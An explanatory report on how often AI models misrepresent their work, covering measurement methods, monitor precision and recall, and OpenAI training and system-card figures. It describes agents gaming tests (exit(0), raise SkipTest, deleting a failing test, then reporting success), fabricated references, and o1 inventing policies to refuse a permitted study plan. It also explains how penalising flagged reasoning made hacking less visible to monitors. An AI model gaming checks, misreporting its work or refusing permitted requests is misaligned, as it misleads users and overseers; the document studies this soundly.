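# How often AI models misrepresent their work: measurements from training and deployment

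## What counts as misrepresentation, and what a rate is made of

AI models that write code, search the web or analyse data usually finish with an account of what they did. Sometimes the account is wrong because it includes a task the model did not complete, a check it did not run or a tool it did not use. Misrepresentation of work means any false or unsupported statement by a model, deliberate or not, about what it did, checked, found or completed. AI developers have tried since 2024 to measure how often this happens when nobody has set up a situation to produce it, and outside researchers began doing the same in 2026. The published figures run from a few cases per 100,000 answers to more than a third of the reports in a sample. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the studies counted and how they looked for it.

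*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands for a programmer) that was asked to update a project's integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. One test was failing, and the agent deleted it. In its chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers or acts, the agent noted the removal and wrote that most of the core functionality remained intact. In its summary for the user, it then wrote "Integration Tests Converted ✅" and listed sixteen converted tests in the file from which it had deleted the failing one.

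### Four kinds of false report

A false report like this one can have quite different origins, and published figures often mix them.

Some misrepresentations are honest errors. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that created four to-do files and reported that the number pending had gone from 6 to 14, when it had gone from 6 to 10. The files existed, and the mistake looks like a miscount. An error in the work is not in itself a misrepresentation, so an agent that writes a faulty program and reports that the program fails has not misrepresented anything.

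Other reports claim more than the evidence supports. In another session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent ran a code checker, kept only the output lines that gave the number of files checked, and reported "All clean." Those lines showed only that the check had run, so they couldn't support a claim that the code had passed. A formatting error turned up later, but the claim would have been unsupported even if the code had contained no errors.

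In the case of the deleted test, the model had information showing that its claim was false, since its reasoning recorded the deletion before its summary reported the conversion. Classifying a misrepresentation as deception requires evidence of this sort, which usually comes from the model's reasoning. The labelling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compare the final answer with the model's settled reasoning, not with every passing thought. They do not accept a contradiction alone as proof, because a typo or an unfinished line of reasoning can also produce one.

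Showing strategic deception, where a model misleads in pursuit of a hidden goal, requires much more evidence. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask for evidence that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading someone as a way to advance that objective, and that it chose its output for that reason. In their example, a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack the facts, it may have learned to agree with users, or it may have an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. Its output would be the same in all three cases. The agent with the deleted test does not meet this standard, because its reasoning shows that it knew about the deletion but shows no plan to fool anyone.

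Studies define "deception" differently. Shi and colleagues apply it to any output that systematically induces false beliefs, whatever the cause. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reserves it for a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the model itself considers false. A made-up citation could count as deception under the first definition but not the second.

Much of the misrepresentation users encounter seems not to be strategic. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold unfinished work on hard tasks, though he had not seen them lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. He calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects its main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training.

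### Why training can reward a false report

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, can reward only what it can detect. If a false claim of success earns the same score as real success, training makes both more likely, and the false claim is often easier to produce. This is a form of reward hacking, earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

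*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reduces the problem to a small calculation. A model must judge whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. No test can confirm the answer "correct", so the model is rewarded for it without a check. The unchecked answer earns *b*, a confirmed counterexample earns *r*, and the model's counterexample works with probability *p*. On a buggy program, bluffing by answering "correct" always earns *b*, while an honest attempt at a counterexample earns *pr* on average. With *b* = 0.8 and *r* = 1, training favours the bluff when *p* = 0.7, because the honest attempt earns only 0.7 on average, and favours the honest attempt when *p* = 0.9.

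In their experiments with small open models, runs that started with *pr* below *b* ended in wholesale bluffing unless the model's honest attempts improved quickly enough during training. No run that started with *pr* above *b* ended that way. Raising the reward for the honest verdict even further did not solve the problem, because when *pr* was three times *b*, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. On a logic task, after a model had collapsed into bluffing, a simple classifier fitted to its internal activations before training could still identify the right answer. This is some reason to call the behaviour bluffing rather than ignorance.

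Human graders leave a similar gap. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to write programs and rewarded it when a program passed its two simplest tests, which stood in for a hurried reviewer. After training, people given ten minutes to judge each program approved 14.3% more of them, but the share of correct programs barely changed.

Often the reward doesn't depend on how the model reports its work. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the same small model twenty times on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded only correct solutions. The runs solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In some of the unadmitted failures, the model just stopped without claiming success. So a misrepresentation rate measured on one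 trained model may not hold even for another model trained the same way.

### The four choices behind a rate

Every published rate rests on a choice of behaviour, unit, population and detector.

What counts as misrepresentation depends on each study's definition. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), has one category for claiming to have completed a task without doing so and another, "lying about tools", for misstating or inventing the results of tools. Neither definition requires proof that the model knew better, despite the word "lying", but the study's category for fabricated facts requires the chain of thought to indicate that the information is untrue. Zhang's category of "overselling" is wider and includes overconfident statements as well as false ones.

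A rate can be measured per claim, per answer, per report or per session of many exchanges. Suppose that 5% of claims are false, independently of one another, and that each report contains six claims. Then 26% of reports (1 − 0.95⁶) contain at least one false claim, as do 71% of sessions with four such reports. Real claims are not independent (Yang and colleagues found more reports with several unfaithful claims than with exactly one), so the actual increase is smaller, but the rate per session will still be higher than the rate per claim for the same behaviour.

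The population is the set of conversations from which the sample comes. Studies of production traffic, meaning real users' conversations and agent sessions with a released model, can sample different populations. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and left out business accounts, file attachments and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) uses logs that developers chose to publish, and these developers lean towards early adopters. The choice of population can greatly affect the measured rate. Using the same judges, Zhang found severe overselling in 1.8% of a public dataset and 0.1% of the sessions from her own organisation, Transluce.

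The detector is the person or system that decides whether a case has occurred. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* relies on developers' corrections, so it misses any problem that a developer fixed without comment or never noticed. Yang and colleagues had one researcher compare each report with the agent's records and another verify the result. Most large studies use a monitor, a second language model that reads another model's reasoning, actions or answers and flags a specified behaviour. The monitor's instructions matter a lot. GPT-6 Astra found 60% of unfaithful claims when Yang and colleagues simply asked it to look for them, and 87% when they used a structured procedure built on the same model.

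### From flags to prevalence

A monitor's flagged rate is the share of items it marks. The quantity of interest is prevalence, the share of items that actually show the behaviour. The table covers 1,000 hypothetical answers.

| | Monitor flags | Monitor does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer misrepresents the work | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Answer is accurate | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

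The flagged rate is 5% and the prevalence is 4%. Precision, the share of flagged answers that misrepresent the work, is 30 of 50, or 60%. Recall, the share of misrepresenting answers that the monitor flags, is 30 of 40, or 75%. The false-positive rate, the share of accurate answers that the monitor flags, is 20 of 960, or about 2.1%.

The 30 correctly flagged answers link these quantities. As a share of all answers they equal the flagged rate times precision, and they also equal prevalence times recall. Setting the two products equal gives

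**prevalence = flagged rate × precision / recall**

and here 5% × 0.60 / 0.75 = 4%. False alarms push the flagged rate above the prevalence and missed cases pull it below, so a poor monitor can land near the right total by luck.

A monitor's precision in one population may not hold in another. If the same monitor is used on traffic where only 4 answers in 1,000 misrepresent the work, it catches 3 of them and wrongly flags about 21 of the 996 accurate ones. Precision drops from 60% to about 12%, and the flagged rate of 2.4% is six times the true rate. Anyone who carried over the old precision would estimate a prevalence of 1.9% instead of 0.4%. When a behaviour is rare, even a low false-positive rate can make many of the flags wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of just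 0.1% makes roughly half of all flags wrong.

An equivalent formula avoids precision. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges, amounts to

**prevalence = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)**

It recovers the right answer in both invented populations if recall and the false-positive rate are the same in each. These may differ if one population has longer sessions or subtler falsehoods. No formula can recover the true rate from a monitor that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a judge that missed about four in five defects, points out that a flagged rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless humans independently check a sample.

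### Opportunities and constructed tests

Misrepresentation arises naturally when nobody asked for it, deliberately trained the model to do it or set up an experiment to produce it. In a constructed test, researchers give a model an opportunity or a reason to misrepresent its work, for instance by asking it to summarise a file that will not open. The difference matters for detectors as well as for rates. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. The method did no better than chance on misleading answers that had emerged from ordinary training.

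A second identity connects the two settings:

**overall rate = chance that an opportunity arises × chance of misrepresentation given the opportunity**

Suppose researchers give a model 200 files that will not open, and it pretends to have read 100 of them. Its misrepresentation rate in the test is 50%. Now suppose that a file fails to open in 1% of the model's production conversations, that the model behaves there as it did in the test, and that it never misrepresents its work otherwise. The same model's overall rate in production is then 1% × 50% = 0.5%.

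The assumption of equal behaviour is the weak point, because the chance of misconduct given an opportunity depends heavily on the opportunity. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) used scenarios in which a goal conflicts with a rule, and the share of runs with misconduct ranged from 0% to 83% across them. An average over such scenarios therefore depends partly on which ones the designers wrote. Models can also often tell that they are being tested, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that this can distort their behaviour.

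Some measurements fall between the two settings. OpenAI's system cards, the reports on testing and safety that it publishes with its models, include results on "challenging prompts", which are real user prompts chosen because they led earlier models to misbehave. This selection inflates the share of opportunities to misbehave. Deployment simulation takes a representative sample of past conversations and has a new model regenerate the next answer, which keeps opportunities about as common as they were in that traffic. OpenAI does not expect this method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so constructed tests are still necessary for rarer behaviour.

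Production rates also depend on how people use a model. If users hand the model in the example longer and harder jobs, so that obstacles arise in 10% of conversations, its overall rate rises from 0.5% to 5% without any change in the model. Greenblatt, who gives models difficult, hard-to-check tasks and lets them run unattended for long stretches, expects people who work closely with a model on routine programming to see far less misrepresentation than he does.

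## Reward hacking caught during the training of OpenAI's reasoning models

Developers can first see a model pass off unfinished work as finished during training. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025), by Bowen Baker and five colleagues, describes a reasoning model that found ways to pass tests without doing the programming they were meant to check. A second model caught it, mostly by reading its chain of thought. The case shows how widely false success can spread once training rewards it, and why its frequency in training is a poor guide to how often users later encounter it.

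### The coding tasks and the monitor

In each task, the model was given a code repository (the folder of files that make up a program) with parts missing, and told to make all the unit tests pass. A unit test runs one small piece of a program and checks the result. The model worked as an agent, alternating between reasoning and actions such as opening or editing a file. OpenAI identifies the model only as being in the same class as o1 or o3-mini, its reasoning models at the time.

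The monitor was GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, with a simple prompt to review the agent's reasoning, actions and final output. For comparison, the researchers also ran a monitor that was given only the actions, such as code edits and commands.

The agent exploited bugs in its training environments, the packages of task, files and scoring program in which it worked. Nobody had asked it to cheat, so the hacking arose naturally, although training rewarded it.

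Reward hacking is not quite the same as misrepresenting work, since an agent that disables the tests and then writes "I disabled the tests" has cheated without stating anything false. In training, though, the test result serves as a report, because the grader takes a pass as proof that the code works. A hacked pass misleads the grader much as the summary in Zhang's example of the deleted test misled the user. A hacking rate counts these false signals of success, whether or not the agent writes anything false.

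### Two exploits that worked almost everywhere

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on the research, names the two main exploits as `exit(0)` and `raise SkipTest`.

The command `exit(0)` ends a program immediately and returns the number zero, which by convention means the program finished without an error. If the program ends before the tests have run, a scoring script that checks only this number will record a success. Programmers can legitimately use `SkipTest`, part of Python's testing tools, to skip a test that cannot run on a particular machine, for example because a library is missing. A skipped test does not count as a failure, so a script that checks only for failures will accept a run in which every test was skipped. In both cases, the agent can pass without writing the missing code.

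An agent can describe such a hack plainly in its reasoning. In an excerpt OpenAI published from a companion experiment, the agent noted that it could define a function that always skips, added "This should skip all tests", and then made the edit.

Both exploits worked in nearly all of the training environments, though this does not mean that the agent cheated in nearly all of its attempts. OpenAI's plot of the hacking rate over the run has two large spikes, one for each exploit. Each time the team noticed an exploit, it fixed the bugs by hand and the rate collapsed. The text gives no percentage for the height of either spike.

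Other hacks depended on the contents of a particular repository. Mowshowitz reproduces several that the researcher Nat McAleese collected from the paper. In one, the agent decompiled leftover program files that contained the solution. In another, it wrote code to search for the test file at runtime and read the expected answer from it. It also replaced pandas, a widely used data library, with an empty stand-in. A flaw of this kind may exist in only one environment, in which case it can't produce a spike across the whole run.

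The monitor helped find the bugs as well as count the hacks. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the researchers discuss patching environments based on attempts the monitor had flagged. A person can check such a flag fairly easily, because the edit either disables the tests or leaves them working. As OpenAI points out, the monitor flagged every example it published, but this is because OpenAI chose the examples from the monitor's flags. The examples therefore show only that those particular flags were right, and can't be used to work out how many hacks the monitor missed.

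### What reading the reasoning added

OpenAI describes the monitor as "far more effective" when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. The announcement supports this with a chart but gives no percentages for recall or false positives. The chart divides the hacks into those that both monitors caught, those that only the reasoning monitor caught, and those that only the action monitor caught. The last group is barely visible, so the reasoning monitor caught almost everything the action monitor did, as well as many other hacks.

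Both main exploits leave a trace in the code, and Mowshowitz wondered why the action monitor had not done better. One plausible explanation is that programmers also skip tests and make programs exit early for legitimate reasons, so whether an edit is a hack can depend on the reason for it. The agent often stated that reason outright in its reasoning, sometimes with the words "Let's hack". OpenAI expects reading the reasoning to become more useful relative to monitoring actions alone as agents produce more complicated work, since a reviewer might easily overlook one planted bug in 10,000 lines of new code.

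A later OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, again found, across a suite of tests, that monitors with access to the reasoning did significantly better than monitors limited to actions. It scores monitors by g-mean², which is recall multiplied by the share of innocent items the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags everything is useless despite its perfect recall, and it scores zero. One that flags half of all items at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

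Neither recall nor g-mean² measures how common hacking is. For example, a monitor would have 90% recall if it caught 4,500 of 5,000 hacks in a training run of 10,000 attempts. It would also have 90% recall if it caught 45 of 50 hacks in another run of the same size, where hacking was a hundredth as common.

Recall is also harder to establish than precision, because it requires finding the hacks that the monitor did not flag, while precision requires checking only the flagged items. Running two monitors side by side helps a little, since each may catch hacks the other misses, but a hack that both miss does not appear in OpenAI's chart. The two monitors were also not independent, because the reasoning monitor read the actions too. Its success on hacks that were visible in the actions is therefore weak evidence of its success on hacks that were hard to see there.

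### Why the frequency does not carry over to deployment

Training and deployment can differ greatly in how often a model has an opportunity to cheat and how often it takes one.

How often a model can cheat in training depends on how well its developer built the environments. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains how developers usually build environments for software repair. They search public repositories for a reported problem that somebody later fixed, restore the code to its state before the fix, and reward the agent if hidden tests pass. If they restore the files but leave the later history in the repository, the agent can look up the fix. An agent can't do this when a user asks it to repair a new bug, because the project's history doesn't contain a fix yet.

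Flaws like this are common. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating agents, reports that its developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during one training run, even though they had audited the environments beforehand. Widely used public collections were among those with problems. SWE-Gym exposed the original fix through the project's history, and SWE-rebench V2 revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Some tasks left little room for honest success, such as those in R2E-Gym that had no problem statement.

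The same model could have a much lower measured hacking rate after those 305 fixes without being any less willing to cheat. A low rate also does not mean that few flaws remain. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that a dedicated "hack agent" searched for weaknesses in environments that had already been cleaned and found many exploits that had never been seen during training.

**Amplification.** Training also changes how often a model takes an opportunity to cheat, and a simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each round of training makes every kind of attempt more or less common in proportion to its average score. An exploit that always earns full reward starts in 0.1% of attempts, and honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. The ratio of exploits to honest attempts then grows fivefold each round (1 / 0.2). The exploit appears in 2.4% of attempts after two rounds,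 38% after four and 76% after five.

A sample from this run could show almost any exploit rate between 0.1% and 76%, depending on the round. The rate also depends on how difficult the tasks are. If honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, the odds of the exploit grow by only 25% each round. The exploit then appears in just 0.3% of attempts after five rounds and takes 31 rounds to reach half. Real training is less regular, and if a model never tries a given exploit, training can't amplify it.

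Small experiments show the same kind of spread. In *Steering RL Training*, researchers rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for solving programming puzzles but left it able to overwrite the function that ran the tests. Without being told to cheat, the model began to do so in every observed run within about 80 to 100 training steps, and it cheated 79% of the time in the evaluation environment. That figure comes from a model that had a working loophole and had been rewarded for using it, so it doesn't measure how often Qwen3-4B cheats in ordinary use.

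A comparison of two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek supports the same conclusion. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave identical tasks to DeepSeek-V3 and its sibling trained with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. R1-Zero hacked rewards substantially more, which the paper describes as strong evidence of an association between reinforcement learning and reward hacking. Because the comparison covers only one pair of models, it cannot show how much reinforcement learning increases reward hacking in general.

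In OpenAI's run, the spikes ended when the team fixed the bugs before release. The peak rate therefore applies to intermediate versions of the model, which the team kept training. Further training should make an exploit less common once it stops earning reward, so a user of the finished model might never see either exploit.

It is less clear whether repairing an environment removes the tendency behind the exploits. A trick that fails in the repaired environment may still work on a user's computer. The model may have learned not to fake success, or only that this trick no longer earns reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), cited in *Avalon-M1*, found that hacks learned in real coding environments generalised to broader misbehaviour, including sabotage. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* summarises the same research more cautiously, as an effect seen under some conditions. It also notes that METR,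 which tests advanced AI models, observed reward hacking in OpenAI's o3 during an evaluation, so repairs during training had evidently not removed the behaviour from OpenAI's reasoning models altogether.

Some developers try to reduce a model's tendency to reward hack directly. After seeing early signs of reward hacking, the *MiMo-V2.6* team wrote training examples in which the model reflects on its faulty reasoning, corrects it and returns to the task as specified. The team reports that this improved the model's alignment. This approach could make reward hacking less frequent in deployment as well as in training, which patching one environment at a time may not do.

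The rate of reward hacking in training can therefore overestimate or underestimate the rate in deployment. It is too high if the flaws were specific to the training environments and the developer fixed them. It could be too low if the model carries the tendency into longer and harder jobs, where obstacles are frequent and nobody is looking for the hack. The 2025 figures show that a reasoning model in commercial development learned to fake success and did so often enough to dominate parts of a training run, but they do not measure how often it does so for users.

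### When a flagged rate falls

When OpenAI's researchers penalised an agent during training for reasoning that the monitor flagged, the agent cheated less, but the monitor now missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

This changes how one should read any series of flagged rates. Suppose that an early version of a model hacks in 20% of attempts and the monitor has 90% recall and no false alarms. The flagged rate is 18%. Some weeks later it has dropped to 2%. Either of these could have happened:

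| | True hacking rate | Recall | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Later version, less hacking | 2.2% | 90% | 2% |
| Later version, less visible hacking | 20% | 10% | 2% |

To tell the two explanations apart, someone has to examine a sample of the unflagged attempts by other means, because the two later rows differ only in those attempts. Checking the flags by hand would not help, since every flag is correct in both rows, making precision 100% in each.

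OpenAI could tell what had happened because the task had one simple exploit that was easy to detect from the agent's actions. The researchers could therefore count the cheating without relying on the monitor under test, which in this experiment saw only the reasoning. The experiment shows that the flagged rate can differ from the true rate, but not how much hacking would go unseen in a normal training run, because a monitor that also read the actions would have caught this exploit more easily. Mowshowitz quotes the researchers' warning that, without an independent count of the cheating, nobody would be able to tell that such an agent was misaligned.

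Weaker pressures might have a similar effect. If a team fixes only the bugs its monitor reveals, training continues to reward the exploits the monitor misses. The researchers raised this possibility about their own patches, in another passage that Mowshowitz reproduces, but said they had so far found no evidence of it.

Flawed rewards may make hacking harder to detect. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models on rewards that departed from the intended goal and tested whether a monitor could recognise the resulting hacks from the models' reasoning. The highest g-mean² was 0.34, not far above the 0.25 for random flagging. Most of the monitor's errors were missed hacks. Replacing a weak monitor with a much newer one, GPT-5.6 Luna, raised the study's two versions of the score by an average of only 0.09 and 0.12.

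The study's examples suggest why a better monitor helped so little. In some cases the models drafted their solution in the reasoning, and the monitor could spot the hack by comparing the draft with the task. On a judging task where the hack was a bias tied to model identity, the reasoning rarely mentioned the bias, so the monitor had little to detect. OpenAI's 2025 result, that reading the reasoning reveals much more than reading the actions, depends on models continuing to write down their intentions. Even a developer that never penalises reasoning needs to measure the monitor's recall again for each new model and each new kind of task.

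### OpenAI's training practice in 2026

OpenAI has long since replaced the class of model that produced the 2025 results, and it has changed how it trains and monitors its models. In 2025 it advised developers not to put strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, however, discusses OpenAI's disclosure that, in part of the training of some recent models, the language models that help to set the reward had been able to read the reasoning. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. Accidental exposure of this kind, unlike the deliberate penalty in the 2025 experiment, could lower recall without anyone intending it.

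In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most risky, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, one of its 2026 models. In the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. According to OpenAI, the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored model itself.

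In the same announcement, OpenAI says that it is improving its reward models, training its models to be more honest about their actions and limitations, and reducing behaviour that exploits weaknesses in graders. All three bear directly on false reports of work, but the announcement gives no rate of reward hacking before or after the changes, so outsiders cannot tell how well they work.

The new monitoring is also of limited use as a measurement because it is meant to interrupt dangerous runs in time. According to OpenAI, the investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. An agent that skips a test and reports success may not fit any of these categories. The company tries to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. A monitor with this purpose should flag too much rather than too little, so a raw count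 of its alerts is a poor estimate of prevalence.

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October 2026 after a pause over a security incident, as Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Days earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under the accompanying guidelines, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, developers should avoid rewarding hacks, use agents and human reviewers to clean up training data, and tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. Automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, which turns the advice of 2025 into a concrete rule. These proposals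 for good practice cover training but not models in use.

By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates, during training and again before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Repeating these tests can help show whether a monitor is flagging less because the model is hacking less or because the monitor is missing more. If the monitor keeps catching the same share of known cases from one version of the model to the next while its flags become rarer, the model is more likely to be hacking less. This inference is weaker if the known cases differ from the hacks the model has actually learned.

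## The first deception rates in system cards, from o1 to GPT-5

OpenAI published its first deception rate for a finished model in September 2024, six months before its account of reward hacking in training. The rate was 0.8% for o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. OpenAI repeated the measurement for o1 that December and found a rate of 0.17%. In August 2025 it published a more ambitious measurement with GPT-5, which had a rate of 2.1%. This higher rate doesn't show that deception increased, because the o1-preview and o1 figures come from invented prompts and the GPT-5 figure comes from conversations resembling real use. The proper comparison for GPT-5 is o3, an earlier reasoning model, for which OpenAI reported 4.8%. How much the fall from 4.8% to 2.1% means depends largely on the errors of the monitor that produced both numbers.

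### What the monitor flagged in o1-preview

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (September 2024) describes a "rudimentary" deception monitor, which was GPT-4o prompted to look for deception in o1-preview's chain of thought and final answer. OpenAI counted a response as deceptive if the model knowingly gave the user incorrect information, or left out something crucial and so risked creating a false belief. This definition is wider than misrepresentation of work because it covers false information on any subject, but narrower because it excludes honest mistakes.

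OpenAI ran the monitor on 102,443 o1-preview responses to synthetic prompts written in the style of ChatGPT conversations. The monitor flagged 811 responses, or 0.79%, and gave a reason for each flag. OpenAI then sorted the flags by reason.

The largest group, with 389 flags, was "intentional hallucinations", where the chain of thought contained some evidence that the model knew its answer was wrong. Most involved requests for articles, books or websites that the model could not look up. In one conversation about brownie recipes, the user asked for more references. The model noted in its chain of thought that it could not retrieve real web addresses, so it should format plausible ones. It then listed a dozen nonexistent recipes with links and descriptions. A reader would naturally assume that the model had found these pages, so the answer also misrepresented its work.

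Another 18 flags were for overconfident answers. In one case, o1-preview was asked for a word that fitted six hints. It settled on "magic", considered other candidates in its reasoning, and then gave "magic" to the user without mentioning any doubt. The remaining flags are less clearly deceptive. In 183 cases the model gave a wrong answer with no sign that it knew the answer was wrong, and OpenAI describes a further 221 as relatively harmless, such as answers cut off for length.

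Since OpenAI's definition requires knowledge, only the first two groups clearly meet it. They make up 407 flags, or 0.40% of the responses and about half of everything the monitor flagged. If the monitor's stated reasons were right, its precision on these prompts was around 50%. That assumption is generous, because a monitor that misreads a chain of thought will probably also misdescribe it.

OpenAI gives a much more favourable figure for the monitor, 92% accuracy on a small internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive o1-preview outputs. Accuracy is the share of all items classified correctly, so it counts both missed cases and false alarms as errors. If the monitor had wrongly flagged 8% of the innocent responses to the synthetic prompts, it would have flagged more than 8,000 responses instead of 811. Perhaps most of its errors in the validation set were missed cases. If all of them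 were, it missed 16% of the deceptive items if those formed half the set, or 40% if they formed a fifth. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare behaviour, because a monitor that never flags anything is 99.6% accurate when 0.4% of responses are deceptive.

According to OpenAI, the monitor found no case of o1-preview deceiving a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request. The invented recipes fit this finding and resemble the "apparent-success-seeking" that Greenblatt later described in Claude.

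### From o1-preview to o1

Three months later, OpenAI's second *o1 System Card* (December 2024) gave a flagged rate of 0.17% for o1, or 180 responses out of 102,443.

| Reason for the flag | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional hallucination | 389 | 43 |
| Unintentional hallucination | 183 | not listed |
| Overconfident answer | 18 | not listed |
| Hallucinated policy | not listed | 91 |
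| Other | 221 | 46 |
| All flags | 811 | 180 |

Half of o1's flags were for "hallucinated policies", where the model made up a rule and withheld an answer because of it. In OpenAI's example, a user wanted help with a study plan. The model reasoned that writing it would be a form of academic cheating, which it called "doping", and told the user only that it could not help. The monitor flagged the response because the model had deliberately left out important information, though OpenAI says it does not regard this as deception as such. The refusal also contains no claim about work the model had done.

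Without the invented policies and the "other" group, 43 flags remain, or about one in 2,400 responses. Intentional hallucinations had fallen ninefold since o1-preview, far more than chance could explain in samples this size.

The monitor may still explain part of the fall. OpenAI had validated it on o1-preview's outputs, and the December card repeats the 92% figure without a new test on o1's. If o1 wrote less openly about making up references, the monitor would have caught a smaller share of cases. *Catching One in Five* gives an example in which a judge finds only about a fifth of defects and reports a defect in one item out of ten, which implies a true rate of 29% to 56%. If the monitor's recall on o1 were that low, the 43 intentional hallucinations it found would imply a total of about 215.

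The categories also changed between the cards. The December card has no category matching the earlier card's 183 unintentional hallucinations, and its "other" group is too small to contain that many. Either o1 made fewer such errors or the monitor had become less likely to flag them, and OpenAI does not say which. The December card's description of the method still refers to o1-preview's completions, apparently left over from the earlier text, although the results are for o1.

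### Why synthetic prompts do not give a rate of use

The o1 rates depend on how many of the synthetic prompts gave the models an opportunity to deceive. If real users asked for references three times as often as the prompts did, and o1-preview behaved the same way, it could produce intentional hallucinations in up to 1.14% of its responses instead of 0.38%. With a search tool, the rate might be far lower. OpenAI does not say in either card how it produced the prompts or how many of them asked for references, so readers cannot convert its figures into a rate for ChatGPT.

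Invented prompts probably also leave out some of the situations in which models misreport their work, such as jobs long enough to be left unfinished or tasks with tools whose output the model could misreport. Neither card has a category for false claims about running checks or completing tasks. The low rates for o1 are therefore almost no evidence of how often it misreports its work in these ways.

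The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either rate alone. The identical totals suggest that both models answered the same prompts, and if so, the mix of requests cannot explain the difference between their rates.

### GPT-5 and conversations resembling production traffic

In August 2025, OpenAI's release announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5*, described deception more explicitly as a product of training, acknowledging that rewards can teach a reasoning model to lie about its work. It reported deception rates of 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT‑5's reasoning responses, measured on "a large set of conversations representative of real production ChatGPT traffic".

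This was a clear improvement on synthetic prompts, since the requests now came in roughly the proportions in which users make them. However, "representative of" production traffic doesn't necessarily mean actual production traffic. GPT-5 had no public users when OpenAI prepared these figures, so OpenAI most likely had the model write new responses to existing or similar conversations. *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, presents the result as monitoring in real-world production, which is probably inaccurate.

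A production-like test of this sort can predict live behaviour reasonably well, judging by another result from the GPT-5 system card. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025), a commentary that quotes the card, includes OpenAI's figures on sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users. GPT-5's main non-reasoning model scored 64% lower for sycophancy than the latest GPT-4o on a fixed set of messages resembling production traffic. In early trials with real users, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free accounts and 75% for paid ones. OpenAI's announcement gives no corresponding live figure for deception.

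The 2.1% also leaves out much of what ChatGPT users saw, because it covers only responses for which GPT-5 reasoned. OpenAI's monitor looked for deception in the chain of thought, but GPT-5's router sent most questions to a fast model and only harder ones to a reasoning model. The rate therefore doesn't measure the chance that any given ChatGPT answer was deceptive.

Mowshowitz quotes a single sentence from the card about the monitor's quality. OpenAI validated the monitor on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations and estimated its precision at 81% and its recall at 84%. In that dataset, about one flag in five was wrong, and the monitor missed about one deceptive conversation in six. The quoted sentence doesn't include the size of the dataset, the share of conversations that were deceptive, or the name of the model that produced them.

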